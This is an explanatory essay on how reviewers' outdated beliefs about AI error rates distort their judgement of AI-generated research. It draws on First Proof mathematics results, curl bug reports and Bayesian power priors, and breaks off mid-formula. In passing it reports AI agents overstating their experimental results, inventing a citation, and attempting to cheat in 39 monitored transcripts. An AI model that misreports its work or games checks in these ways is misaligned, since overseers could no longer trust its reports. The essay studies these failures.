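# Stale priors about AI reliability in the review of AI-generated research

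## What a reviewer's discount on AI research is, and how it goes out of date

In October 2026, Daniel Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* that many users of curl, the open-source data-transfer program he maintains, still believe that most of the AI bug reports it receives are made up. Made-up reports had nearly stopped that spring, and the AI reports the project now receives are usually accurate, though far too long.

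The belief that AI-generated security reports were unreliable had been right not long before. In January 2026, the curl project stopped paying outsiders for reports of security flaws because it was getting too many worthless AI submissions to handle, according to the Linux news site LWN. The reports later got better, but many users didn't notice because, unlike the maintainers, they don't read them.

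A reviewer here is anyone who judges research that AI systems produce, such as a journal referee, a conference committee, or a laboratory manager deciding which of an AI agent's findings to build on. Many reviewers learned from earlier systems that AI work is often wrong, so they marked it down. Some may keep marking it down by the same amount after the systems have changed.

### The basic terms

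The error rate is the share of AI-produced results of a given kind that turn out wrong when someone checks them. If specialists check 100 AI-written proofs and find a fatal gap in 12, the error rate for proofs of that kind is 12%. An error rate should specify the task and the date, because AI performance can vary greatly with both. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed on their own at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of tasks in writing the software that serves a finished model to its users. For research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Not every failure in these figures is an error, since an agent that stops and reports that it is stuck has misled nobody.

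The error rate that matters to a reviewer is the rate across all the AI-generated work they receive, which comes from good and bad systems and from careful and careless users. It can be much higher than the error rate of the best model used by an expert.

A reviewer's prior is the probability they assign to a result being sound before they examine it. A reviewer who expects one in five AI-written papers to hold up has a prior of 20% for such papers. That prior is accurate if 80% of them are unsound.

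A model generation is a set of AI models released at about the same time and with similar abilities. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both current in the spring of 2026, belong to the same generation. A referee who caught one of them inventing a reference in May 2026 learned more about that generation than about models released the following winter.

The discount is the amount by which a reviewer lowers a judgement because they know the work is AI's. Reviewers give a blind rating without knowing whether a work comes from AI, and a labelled rating when they do know. If referees give a paper 6 out of 10 blind, and similar referees give it 5 when they know that an AI wrote it, the discount is one point.

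Researchers measure the discount by keeping the work the same and changing what reviewers are told about AI's part in it. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of scientific abstracts, disclosed a language model's part in the writing to some readers but not others. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had AI models review 150 conference submissions, changing only the AI-use statement.

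Without such a comparison, a rating from a reviewer who knows the work came from AI is hard to interpret. It reflects both the merits of the work and the reviewer's discount, and the size of either can't be worked out from the rating alone. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars in computing resources and six days. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' attempts, knowing that they came from AI, and rejected both. The researchers list that knowledge as a limitation, and add that the reviewers may have preferred their own approach. The rejections were probably still deserved. The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and found that the agents had dropped promising directions because of poor or synthetic data and had finished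 with over half of one budget unspent.

### Why the prior matters even to a careful reader

A prior affects even a careful reviewer's judgment of a paper whenever reading can miss a flaw. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

Suppose that sound work passes a first reading 90% of the time and flawed work passes 30% of the time. These numbers, and the priors below, are invented for illustration. If $p$ is the reviewer's prior, the chance that a result is sound once it has passed is

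$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.3\,(1-p)}$$

Two reviewers read the same paper with the same care. The first expects 20% of AI results to be sound, and so puts the chance that this paper is sound at 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or 43%. The second expects 70% to be sound, and puts the chance at 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.09), or 88%.

A pass is three times as likely for sound work as for flawed work (90% against 30%), so it triples the odds that the work is sound. The sceptic's odds go from 1:4 to 3:4, and the other reviewer's from 7:3 to 7:1. The reading gave both reviewers the same amount of evidence, so the gap between them comes entirely from what they believed before they opened the paper. To become as confident as the other reviewer, the sceptic would need about two more independent passes, each as informative as the first. A second reading by the same person is seldom independent,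 because people tend to overlook the same things again.

A stronger check narrows the gap between the two reviewers. If only 1% of flawed results could pass, the sceptic would end at 96% and the other reviewer above 99%, and their initial disagreement would hardly matter. Some AI work now comes with a check about that strong. Stenberg notes that AI bug reports often include a good reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault, which a maintainer can run. A reviewer's prior matters most for results that the reviewer can assess only by reading and judging, which make up a large part of research.

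### Three sources of a discount

A discount can come from an accurate belief, an outdated belief or a bias. Economists who study discrimination make similar distinctions. They traditionally ask whether an employer who treats two groups differently does so from dislike ("taste-based" discrimination) or from a correct belief about average productivity ("statistical" discrimination). In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2025) add a third possibility, that the employer's belief is false. Fewer than 7% of the empirical papers they reviewed had considered this possibility, and they show that analysts who leave it out mistake false beliefs for dislike.

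This example uses the same invented numbers as before. Three reviewers each reject the same AI paper after it has passed a first reading. For human work, all three accept any paper they think is more likely to be sound than not.

- One works at a time when only 20% of AI results are sound, and knows it. This reviewer ends at 43% and declines. The belief is accurate, and so the discount is warranted: anyone with accurate, current beliefs would apply it too.
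- Another learned the 20% figure from an earlier model generation, but the share of sound results has since risen to 70%. This reviewer also ends at 43% and declines, on an outdated belief.
- The last knows that the share is now 70% and ends at 88%, but demands 90% from AI work while asking only 50% of human work. If nothing about the work justifies the higher bar, that is a bias, since the lower judgement remains although the belief is accurate.

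An observer can't tell the three decisions apart without further evidence, especially about what the reviewer believes. A real reviewer's decision may well be a mixture of the three. If a reviewer takes three points off an AI paper and a well-informed colleague would take off one, then one point of the discount is warranted and the other two need explaining.

An outdated belief differs from other mistaken beliefs in that it was reasonable when the reviewer formed it. Bohren and colleagues attribute inaccurate beliefs partly to missing information and partly to faulty reasoning, such as stereotypes that exaggerate the differences between two groups. An outdated belief can arise without any faulty reasoning. In January 2026, a curl user had good reason to assume that AI bug reports were made up, and trusting them would have been a mistake. The reports later changed, but the user could easily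 have missed the change and kept the old belief.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a similar problem for people who work with a single AI system. They learn through repeated use when to rely on it, and an update disrupts what they have learned. A doctor might enter the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after it, and get two different diagnoses. In earlier experiments that Hatherley cites, the joint accuracy of person and machine dropped sharply after such an update, then recovered as users adjusted. This recovery depends on continued use. A referee who has stopped reading AI papers doesn't get the new evidence that a doctor gets just by consulting the system every day.

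The remedy depends on why a reviewer discounts AI research. An accurate belief about AI reliability needs no correction, and talking the reviewer out of it would make their judgements worse. If the belief is outdated, the reviewer needs new evidence about current systems. For mistaken beliefs in general, Bohren and colleagues suggest giving people the correct figures. A biased reviewer already has those figures, so repeating them will do little. The review procedure has to change instead, for instance by hiding authorship until the reviewer has given a rating, or by setting one standard of proof for all work in advance.

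Choosing the wrong remedy does harm. Hiding the AI label from a reviewer whose low opinion of AI research is accurate deprives them of useful information, and treating an outdated belief as prejudice may offend a reviewer who would have changed their mind after reading a page of recent results.

### What each mistake costs

*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) recounts a distinction that Parasuraman and Riley drew in 1997 between disuse, where people reject or neglect a capable automated system, and misuse, where they rely on a system beyond its competence. Too large a discount on AI research leads to disuse, and too small a discount leads to misuse.

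Suppose 100 AI results reach a reviewer and 70 are sound. At the pass rates above, 63 sound results and 9 flawed ones pass the first reading. The reviewer with the outdated prior of 20% rejects all 72, losing 63 sound findings to keep out 9 flawed ones. Now suppose that only 20 of the 100 are sound, but the reviewer believes that 70 are. Then 18 sound results and 24 flawed ones pass the first reading, and the reviewer accepts all 42, even though most are flawed.

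Whether it is worse to accept a flawed result or reject a sound one depends on what the results are for. In software security, rejecting a sound finding can be worse. Stenberg argues that ignoring a real vulnerability because an AI found it leaves users exposed. In other fields, a false result may do far more damage than a missed one. A reviewer who considers accepting a flawed result nine times as harmful as losing a sound one should require at least a 90% chance that a result is sound before accepting it. This threshold is a reason to check further before deciding, and it doesn't discount AI research as long as it also applies to human work.

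These decisions are becoming more frequent. The share of math preprints that acknowledged AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research itself (Abrishami, 2026, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to company figures in Mint (*AI's role in building AI surging?*). "Led" means that the AI could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.

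Some of this work concerns AI safety. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, working on its own, had found ways to reduce each of ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models. On deception, its methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, compared with 20% for methods from experienced human researchers, who could not test and revise theirs as Claude could. A monitor also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. A reviewer who dismissed all this because of the quality of AI research in 2024 would be rejecting usable safety methods.

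That project used benchmarks chosen in advance to decide whether a fix worked (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). Much safety research has no test that clear. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that research on making models more capable usually has targets that are easy to measure, while research on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend) often rests on judgement about indirect signs. If so, a blanket discount on AI work will fall more heavily on safety research than on capability research, because a sceptical reviewer can often dismiss an argument more easily than a benchmark score.

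The opposite mistake, trusting AI research too much, also does more harm in safety work than in most fields. Most fields eventually correct their errors, as later experiments fail or products break. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot count on this, because a mistaken finding that a new model is safe could lead a company to deploy a dangerous one before anyone discovers the mistake. They also expect AI's errors to be harder to spot than human ones, because training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI may also make errors that no reviewer thinks to look for. In their example, an agent names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

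This argument concerns a different number in the Bayes example, the 30% of flawed work that passes a reading. If AI's flaws are better hidden and 60% of flawed results pass, the reviewer with a prior of 70% ends at 78% instead of 88%. If flawed work passes as often as sound work, reading adds no information and the reviewer stays at 70%. So a reviewer could know the current AI error rate exactly, find it no higher than the human one, and still be right to trust a passing AI result somewhat less. Bowkis and colleagues argue for this possibility but do not measure it, so we don't know how large that discount should be.

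## How far the error rates of AI research have fallen, and where they have not

The best evidence on how fast AI error rates have fallen comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not yet published. It ran three rounds in 2026, each with ten new problems. The top score was two correct answers in February, six in June and nine in October.

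### The three rounds

The February round was informal. Eleven mathematicians took ten questions from their own work, each with a proof of roughly five pages or less, and posted them on February 5. They kept the answers encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions with AI. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) set no grading scheme and stated that the list should not count as a benchmark. The mathematicians also tested two public models themselves, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, and the mathematician who contributed each question then commented on the best answer.

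Two answers, to the ninth and tenth questions, were correct. Tamara Kolda, who set the tenth, found that the AI's method needed less computation than the human solution, and she planned to borrow from the AI's method. Many of the failures on other questions were crude. One task was to construct a random process without using certain polynomials, but the models used them. In another answer, a model relied on a short sketch from mathematician Martin Hairer's home page and described it as a detailed proof. On another question, a model invented a paper in one run and credited it with the result.

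In the project's June round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026, *First Proof Second Batch*) ran every system themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. They admitted only public models and software built on them. The four systems were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and check its work along the way. The harnesses were ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, Moonshot from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton.

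Thirty specialists graded the 39 answers without knowing which system had written each one. At least two of them read each answer and rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection. The first two ratings counted as a pass. A mathematical gap could count as minor only if the referee was so sure an expert could fill it that nobody would need to check the repair. ProofCouncil passed on six problems, Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on five each, and Momus on one. Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system.

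The October round allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages, up from 8 in June, and changed how answers were scored. Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University and gave each anonymised answer separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution of earlier work. Wrong answers could now score below zero, which First Proof (2026) introduced to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI mathematics, reports that blank answers and admitted partial results scored zero for correctness, and that an answer passed if its average correctness score was at least 0.5.

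First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) reports results for five systems on ten problems. ProofCouncil returned, now built mainly on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and passed on nine. GPT-6 Astra on its own, with one query per problem, passed on seven. MerLean, another harness that uses Astra, passed on four, and Siege, Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5, passed on three. Humanize, which runs Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), passed on none. Each problem was solved by at least one system. OpenAI and Anthropic both donate to the project, but the reviewers did not know whose answers they were reading.

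### Why other scores are in circulation

Three different counts of the problems AI solved in February have appeared in print. *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) gives the organisers' figure of two. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) lists at least five of the company's own answers as probably correct, but they came from an unreleased model that staff had guided with feedback from experts. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences counts at least six problems solved across all entrants. Two is the right figure for public models working without help. Even that is generous as a measure of a typical answer, because it is based on the best answer from several runs, and some of the other runs on the ninth question were wrong.

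Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reported June scores of "six or seven" for ProofCouncil and four to five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and attributed the ranges to answers of borderline acceptability. The project's published decisions, however, add up to exactly six and five. ProofCouncil's possible seventh is Problem 6, where errors in OpenAI's service stopped it from producing any answer. Abouzaid and colleagues thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have earned the top rating there, because ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model it runs on, did. The project's October press release describes nine as two more than ProofCouncil's previous score, which is correct only if Problem 6 counts as solved. ChatGPT's score falls to four when Problem 6 is excluded for every system, as in Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCouncil*, who compare ProofCouncil's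 six of nine with ChatGPT's four of nine.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) claims ten out of ten on the June problems for Ansatz, a newer system from much the same UCLA group that entered Moonshot. An AI verifier, not a panel of referees, accepted nine of those answers, and the tenth was a partial result. The searches also ran longer than the competition allowed, so this score isn't comparable with the referees' scores.

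### How much ten problems can show

Ten problems leave a lot of room for luck. If a system solves a fraction $\hat p$ of $n$ problems, the Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that are compatible with the result at the 95% level:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

| Round | System | Answers given | Correct, of 10 | 95% interval |
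|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Best of ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think | several per problem | 2 | 6–51% |
| June | ProofCouncil | 9 | 6 | 31–83% |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | 24–76% |
| June | Moonshot | 10 | 5 | 24–76% |
| June | Momus | 10 | 1 | 2–40% |
| October | ProofCouncil | 10 | 9 | 60–98% |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 40–89% |
| October | MerLean | 10 | 4 | 17–69% |
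| October | Siege | fewer than 10 | 3 | 11–60% |
| October | Humanize | 10 | 0 | 0–28% |

The intervals for the best February and October results don't overlap. If the true success rate had not changed, a gap at least as large as the one between two successes in February and nine in October would appear less than 1% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). The rise from six in June to nine in October is much weaker evidence of improvement, because a gap at least that large would appear about 30% of the time even with no real change.

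These calculations treat the problems as equally hard, but nobody knows whether they were. The questions, scoring and conditions changed between rounds, so *From Solvers to Research* advises against combining the June and October results into one success rate. The project's choices probably didn't make the problems easier. The page limit for the human proofs rose from 5 to 8 to 12, though length is only a rough guide to difficulty. Before the June round, the organisers tried their candidate problems on several models, including a weaker version of ChatGPT 5.5, with a 30-minute limit. Those models solved none of the ten problems that went into the test.

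Picking the top scorer also exaggerates the trend, because the best of five systems will tend to look better than it is. OpenAI's single-query entries, which avoid this problem, went from five in June to seven in October, a smaller rise that could easily be due to chance. The large fall in the error rate since February is therefore well supported for the best systems on short, well-posed proofs, but its exact size is uncertain. A reviewer who still expects four in five such answers to be wrong, as in February, is almost certainly out of date about ProofCouncil, though an expectation of one in three might still be accurate.

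### Correct answers with poor citations

Citation improved more slowly than correctness. In October, reviewers found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and in seven of ProofCouncil's, according to First Proof. Exposition was also weak, with a third of ProofCouncil's answers receiving negative average scores.

In the June reports, referees flagged missing or wrong references in at least eight of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten answers. ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about paper Möbius bands followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz, in places line by line, and kept its terminology and labels without citing it. The referees passed the answer because the mathematics was right, but Abouzaid and colleagues write that a journal would probably have rejected it at once if a person had submitted it.

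A reviewer therefore needs separate priors for different parts of the same paper. In October it was reasonable to expect a GPT-6 Astra proof to be correct and its references to be inadequate. A reviewer who marks the whole paper down for its references doubts the mathematics more than the evidence now justifies. Excusing inadequate references because the proof is correct would also be a mistake, and unfair to the people whose work the proof uses.

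### Research that is still mostly wrong

First Proof covers only the last and best-defined stage of research, when somebody has already found the right question and knows that it has an answer. Abouzaid and colleagues noted in February that their test left out choosing questions and developing new theories. AI systems get much worse results when they have to decide what to try.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They already had information about the human method, so their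 results are weaker evidence of their ability to invent one.

The overstated write-ups matter most to a reviewer, because anyone who read only the write-up would have overrated the method. In this case, even a reader who had followed every advance in mathematics would have been right to heavily discount an agent's account of its own experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) supports the same conclusion. The agents did all the engineering on their two research questions, but the researchers who wrote the original papers still rejected both results. Two rejections can't establish a rate, since by the same Wilson formula, zero successes out of two is compatible with a success rate of up to 66%. The logs are better evidence than the verdicts because they show the agents giving up promising directions for bad reasons.

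These findings will also become outdated. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 are both older than GPT-6 Astra, the main model in ProofCouncil's October entry. For now, the First Proof scores give reviewers no reason to stop discounting open-ended experimental work, because skill at proving a stated lemma and skill at running a research project can improve at very different speeds.

### What OpenAI's October release adds

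On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. It described 63% of the problems as fully solved and reported special cases for another 27%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the collection four days later, by which time OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

Withdrawals affected just under 1% of the 372 problems, and withdrawals and repairs together affected under 5%. Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal in frontier mathematics. Readers had had only four days to check hundreds of papers, one of them 199 pages long, so the count could only go up as they read more. About 42% of the results came with a computer-checked proof, which makes a later withdrawal unlikely. If all 17 withdrawals and repairs were among the remaining results, the rate for those was already about 8%. That is still far below the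 February error rate for public models, even though human mathematicians had not solved these problems.

OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to get these papers, so roughly nine attempts in ten led to nothing it released. The low withdrawal rate applies to the papers that came through this selection, not to what a mathematician would get by giving the model one new open problem.

An AI system can fail to solve a problem without making a false claim, so a failed attempt might not mislead the mathematician who reads it. Schmitt and colleagues ran ProofCouncil on 30 open problems collected from researchers, who had reviewed 21 of the replies to their own problems. Five were complete solutions and two more looked promising. Eight contained useful partial progress, and four had no apparent errors but hardly any progress. The last two solved an easier version of the problem than the researcher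 intended. No reviewer found a false proof of the stated problem.

ProofCouncil failed on two thirds of these problems, but it misled its readers at most twice in 21 replies, and the reviewers noticed both times. The rate of misleading replies is closer to the error rate that a reviewer needs. Similarly, Siege solved three of ten problems in October, but according to the results from First Proof, it left some of the other seven unanswered, so it gave fewer than seven wrong answers.

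### Are the remaining errors harder to spot?

One reason to keep discounting AI-generated research after error rates fall is that the remaining errors may be harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues expect this in AI alignment research. The idea can be checked in mathematics, where specialists can usually agree in the end on whether a proof works.

There is good evidence of hidden errors in AI-generated mathematics. In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro offered a complete proof that a certain random equation has at most one long-run equilibrium. The argument cited a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, and the whole difficulty of the problem lay in that gap. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would struggle to isolate the mistake. On Problem 8, ProofCouncil relied on a claim that its citations didn't support. The referees thought the claim was probably true, spent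 a long time looking for a proof, and debated whether to reject the answer or ask for major revisions.

AI checking missed the same gap. ProofCouncil uses one copy of a model to write a proof and another to criticise it. It releases an answer only when a new critic with no memory of earlier drafts also accepts it. The critic accepted the flawed proof of Problem 8. When Schmitt and colleagues later gave the proof to GPT-5.5 Pro for a separate review, the model identified roughly the right weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It identified the gap as serious after it was shown the human solution.

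Fresh critics did help on Problem 10. The critic that had followed the drafts accepted seven versions of an incomplete proof, and critics that had not seen the earlier drafts rejected all seven.

Hidden errors had already appeared in February, however. OpenAI at first thought its February answer to Problem 2 was probably correct, and changed its assessment after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Mohammed Abouzaid found the flaw in an answer to the eighth February question only after reading it carefully. Harvard FAS reports that the organisers found some of that round's solutions nearly impossible to vet. Obvious errors also still occurred in June. The first page of Momus's answer to Problem 4 contained two false inequalities, which a referee refuted by checking how each side changes with scale.

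The errors that remain could well be harder to spot on average. A system that checks its own work removes the mistakes its checker can detect, so hard-to-spot mistakes make up a larger share of what is left, even if they also become rarer.

A check that removes most errors can leave a reader missing a larger share of those that remain, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 40 of 100 answers contain an obvious error and 10 others contain a hidden one, and that a reader misses 10% of the obvious errors and 80% of the hidden ones. The reader lets through 12 of the 50 flawed answers, or 24%. If the system adds a check that repairs 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the hidden ones, four obvious errors and seven hidden ones remain. The reader then lets through 6 of these 11 flawed answers, or 55%.

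A flawed answer is now more than twice as likely to get past the reader, but only half as many get past because flawed answers are much rarer. If the reader passes 90% of sound answers, the chance that a passing answer is sound rises from 79% to 93%. The objection therefore justifies a discount somewhat larger than one based on the new error rate alone. The old discount would be justified only if hidden errors became more common relative to sound answers, not just a larger share of the remaining errors.

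Nobody has measured whether flaws in AI-generated proofs have become harder for specialists to spot. A direct test would give specialists flawed proofs from several model generations and count how often they missed the flaw on first reading. First Proof's verdicts can't provide this number because the referees' decision is the standard of correctness. Any answer with an error they missed was recorded as correct.

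The June reports help reviewers decide where to look for errors. The referees repeatedly described answers that treated routine steps in great detail but rushed the hardest one, appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author. All three referees caught this. A reader who starts with the hardest step and checks the source cited for it is more likely to find such an error than one who reads every line with equal care.

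### The best system and the submission pool

The falling error rates belong to particular systems, and a reviewer usually receives work from many. Let $s_i$ be the share of AI submissions that comes from source $i$, and $e_i$ the error rate of that source. The error rate of the whole pool is then

$$E_{\text{pool}} = \sum_i s_i\, e_i$$

If 30% of submissions come from a system with an error rate of 10%, and the other 70% from systems with an error rate of 80%, the overall error rate is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.59. A reviewer who knows only that a paper is labelled "AI" would be right to put the chance of error at 59%, but that estimate is far too high for a paper known to come from the better system.

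First Proof's October round comes close to this in practice. Excluding Siege, which did not answer every problem, the other four systems gave 40 answers, of which 20 (50%) fell short. In June, 22 of 39 answers (56%) had fallen short. Over the same period, ProofCouncil's failures dropped from three of nine answers to one of ten. A referee who read all of these answers without knowing their sources would have seen only a modest improvement. The organisers chose which systems to include, so these percentages don't describe what a journal receives, but the arithmetic is the same.

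Humanize accounts for much of the difference. Every one of its answers contained major errors, and reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. A mathematician's low expectations from February were therefore still accurate in October for some of the work that could arrive for review. Such work can keep arriving as long as people use systems with the old error rates.

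The model's name isn't enough to predict the error rate either. GPT-6 Astra passed on seven problems by itself and on nine inside ProofCouncil, but MerLean passed on only four using the same model alongside another. Part of the difference comes from spending. ProofCouncil's October run cost $1,888 and the single queries to Astra cost $36, so an author who can't afford the harness may submit work with a higher error rate from the same model. But spending more doesn't guarantee a better answer, as Humanize's run showed at about $2,000.

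The share of submissions that comes from each system can therefore affect the pool's error rate more than the quality of the best system does. In the example above, cutting the better system's error rate from 10% to 2% lowers the pool's rate only from 59% to 57%. If the better system instead supplied 70% of submissions, and no model changed, the pool's rate would fall to 31%. A reviewer who sees only the label "AI" has to use the pool's rate. If authors also state which model and harness they used, the reviewer can start from that system's record.

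## How a belief about a changing error rate should be revised

A new system's record is usually short, and most reviewers have much more experience with its predecessors. How fast they should revise their beliefs about its error rate depends on how relevant that older experience still is.

Suppose a reviewer has thoroughly checked 40 results from old models and found 32 of them wrong, an error rate of 80%. A new generation of models then comes out with an error rate of only 20%. The reviewer doesn't know this and can learn it only by checking more results. These numbers are invented, but the lowest failure rate in First Proof fell by even more between February and October.

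### If the rate never changed

Suppose for now that every AI result, old or new, has the same unknown chance $\theta$ of being wrong. The chance of a particular series of $n$ checks with $k$ errors is then $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$. Statisticians usually describe the reviewer's starting belief about $\theta$ with a beta distribution, because its formula has the same form:

$$p(\theta) \propto \theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$$

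Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions together. The product is another beta distribution, with $\alpha + k$ in place of $\alpha$ and $\beta + n - k$ in place of $\beta$. Its mean is the reviewer's new estimate of the error rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\alpha + k}{\alpha + \beta + n}$$

This is the beta-binomial model, which treats the starting belief as a set of earlier checks that found $\alpha$ errors and $\beta$ sound results. If the reviewer starts with almost no opinion, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are close to zero and the estimate is about total errors divided by total checks, here 32/40, or 80%. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) uses a version of this rule as the benchmark for people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy.

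For a fixed rate, the rule is right to treat all checks alike. A result from two years ago is as informative about $\theta$ as one from this morning, so ignoring it would waste evidence. The rule also implies that each new result should matter less than the one before. If $x_n$ is 1 for a wrong result and 0 for a sound one, the estimate changes by

$$\hat\theta_n - \hat\theta_{n-1} = \frac{x_n - \hat\theta_{n-1}}{n}$$

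When the estimated error rate is a running average of all checks, the 41st check moves it 1/41 of the way towards the latest result, and the 401st moves it 1/401 of the way. This shrinking weight makes sense when the true rate is fixed, because an estimate from 400 checks is already accurate to within a few percentage points and one more result is mostly noise.

These shrinking steps make the estimate too slow to adjust when the rate changes. If one in five of the new results is wrong, then after $m$ new checks the reviewer's estimate is $(32 + 0.2m)/(40 + m)$. The estimate falls to 50% after 40 new checks and to 25% after 440. A referee who checks four AI papers a month would need more than nine years to get to 25%, and by then nobody would be using those models. A more experienced reviewer, with 400 old checks and the same 80% error rate, would need 4,400 new checks to get to 25%.

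### Counting old checks for less

A simple repair is to count each old check as a fraction of a new one. Call this fraction the carry-over weight, $a$. At $a = 1$ an old check counts in full, and at $a = 0$ the reviewer ignores it. The estimate becomes

$$\hat\theta = \frac{32a + 0.2m}{40a + m}$$

Setting this equal to 0.5 gives $m = 40a$, and setting it equal to 0.25 gives $m = 440a$. The table also covers the case where the reviewer's first two new results are both sound.

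| Carry-over weight | The 40 old checks count as | New checks to reach 50% | New checks to reach 25% | Estimate after two sound results in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 440 | 76% |
| 0.25 | 10 | 10 | 110 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 44 | 53% |

Before any new checks, the estimate is 80% in every row, whatever the weight. A lower weight makes the reviewer less sure of the old figure, so new checks change the estimate faster.

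The last column shows the risk of giving old checks a low weight. Suppose the new models still err 80% of the time. About 4% of reviewers who check two results would then find both sound by luck. Those reviewers would lower their estimate of the error rate from 80% to 53% at a weight of 0.1, and to zero at a weight of 0. A reviewer who gives old checks full weight would rightly stay close to 80%.

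### Where the weight comes from

Medical statisticians have used this kind of weight for decades, because they often have a large past trial that resembles a small new one without quite matching it. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed raising the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1 before combining it with the new data. They called the result a power prior. For the 40 old checks, this means

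$$\left[\theta^{32}(1-\theta)^{8}\right]^{a} = \theta^{32a}(1-\theta)^{8a}$$

which is the same as multiplying both counts by $a$. *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* applies the method to counts in this way, and also adds one success and one failure to the weighted totals. With that addition, a reviewer who gives the old record a weight of zero starts from 50%.

The choice of weight can change the conclusion. Ibrahim and Chen illustrate this with a trial of the drug AZT in 183 patients with hereditary clotting disorders, using an earlier AZT trial in 823 other patients as the historical data. With an average weight of 0.02 on the earlier trial, the 95% interval for the drug's effect ran from a clear benefit to a clear harm. With an average weight of 0.53, the interval just excluded zero, in the drug's favour. Ibrahim and Chen therefore recommend repeating an analysis with several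 weights, some small and some large. A reviewer can do the same, and doesn't need to settle on a weight if the decision about an AI-generated paper is the same at 0.1 and at 1.

In draft guidance from January 2026, the FDA, the US drug regulator, describes the same danger that the reviewer with 40 old checks faces. When a company tests an approved adult drug in children, the adult data would often overwhelm the children's data if given full weight, whatever the new trial found. The FDA tells companies to consider how recent the old data are and whether anything important has changed since. It also warns that using too little of the old data wastes evidence and makes a larger trial necessary.

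The FDA considers it natural to be sceptical of a new drug when several closely related ones have failed. Similarly, new AI models are often built by the same companies as the old ones, with similar training methods, so they may share some weaknesses. This is a good reason to give the old models' record some weight.

The weight doesn't have to be the same for every kind of error. Because citations improved more slowly than correctness in First Proof, a reviewer who had learned in June to distrust an AI's references should have kept most of that distrust in October. There was less reason to doubt ProofCouncil's October mathematics because of its June failures. Different generations can also have different weights, just as Ibrahim and Chen allow a separate weight for each past study.

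### How large the weight should be

The best weight depends on how far the error rate has moved. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived a formula for it. With $n_0$ old checks and a single rate to estimate, it is

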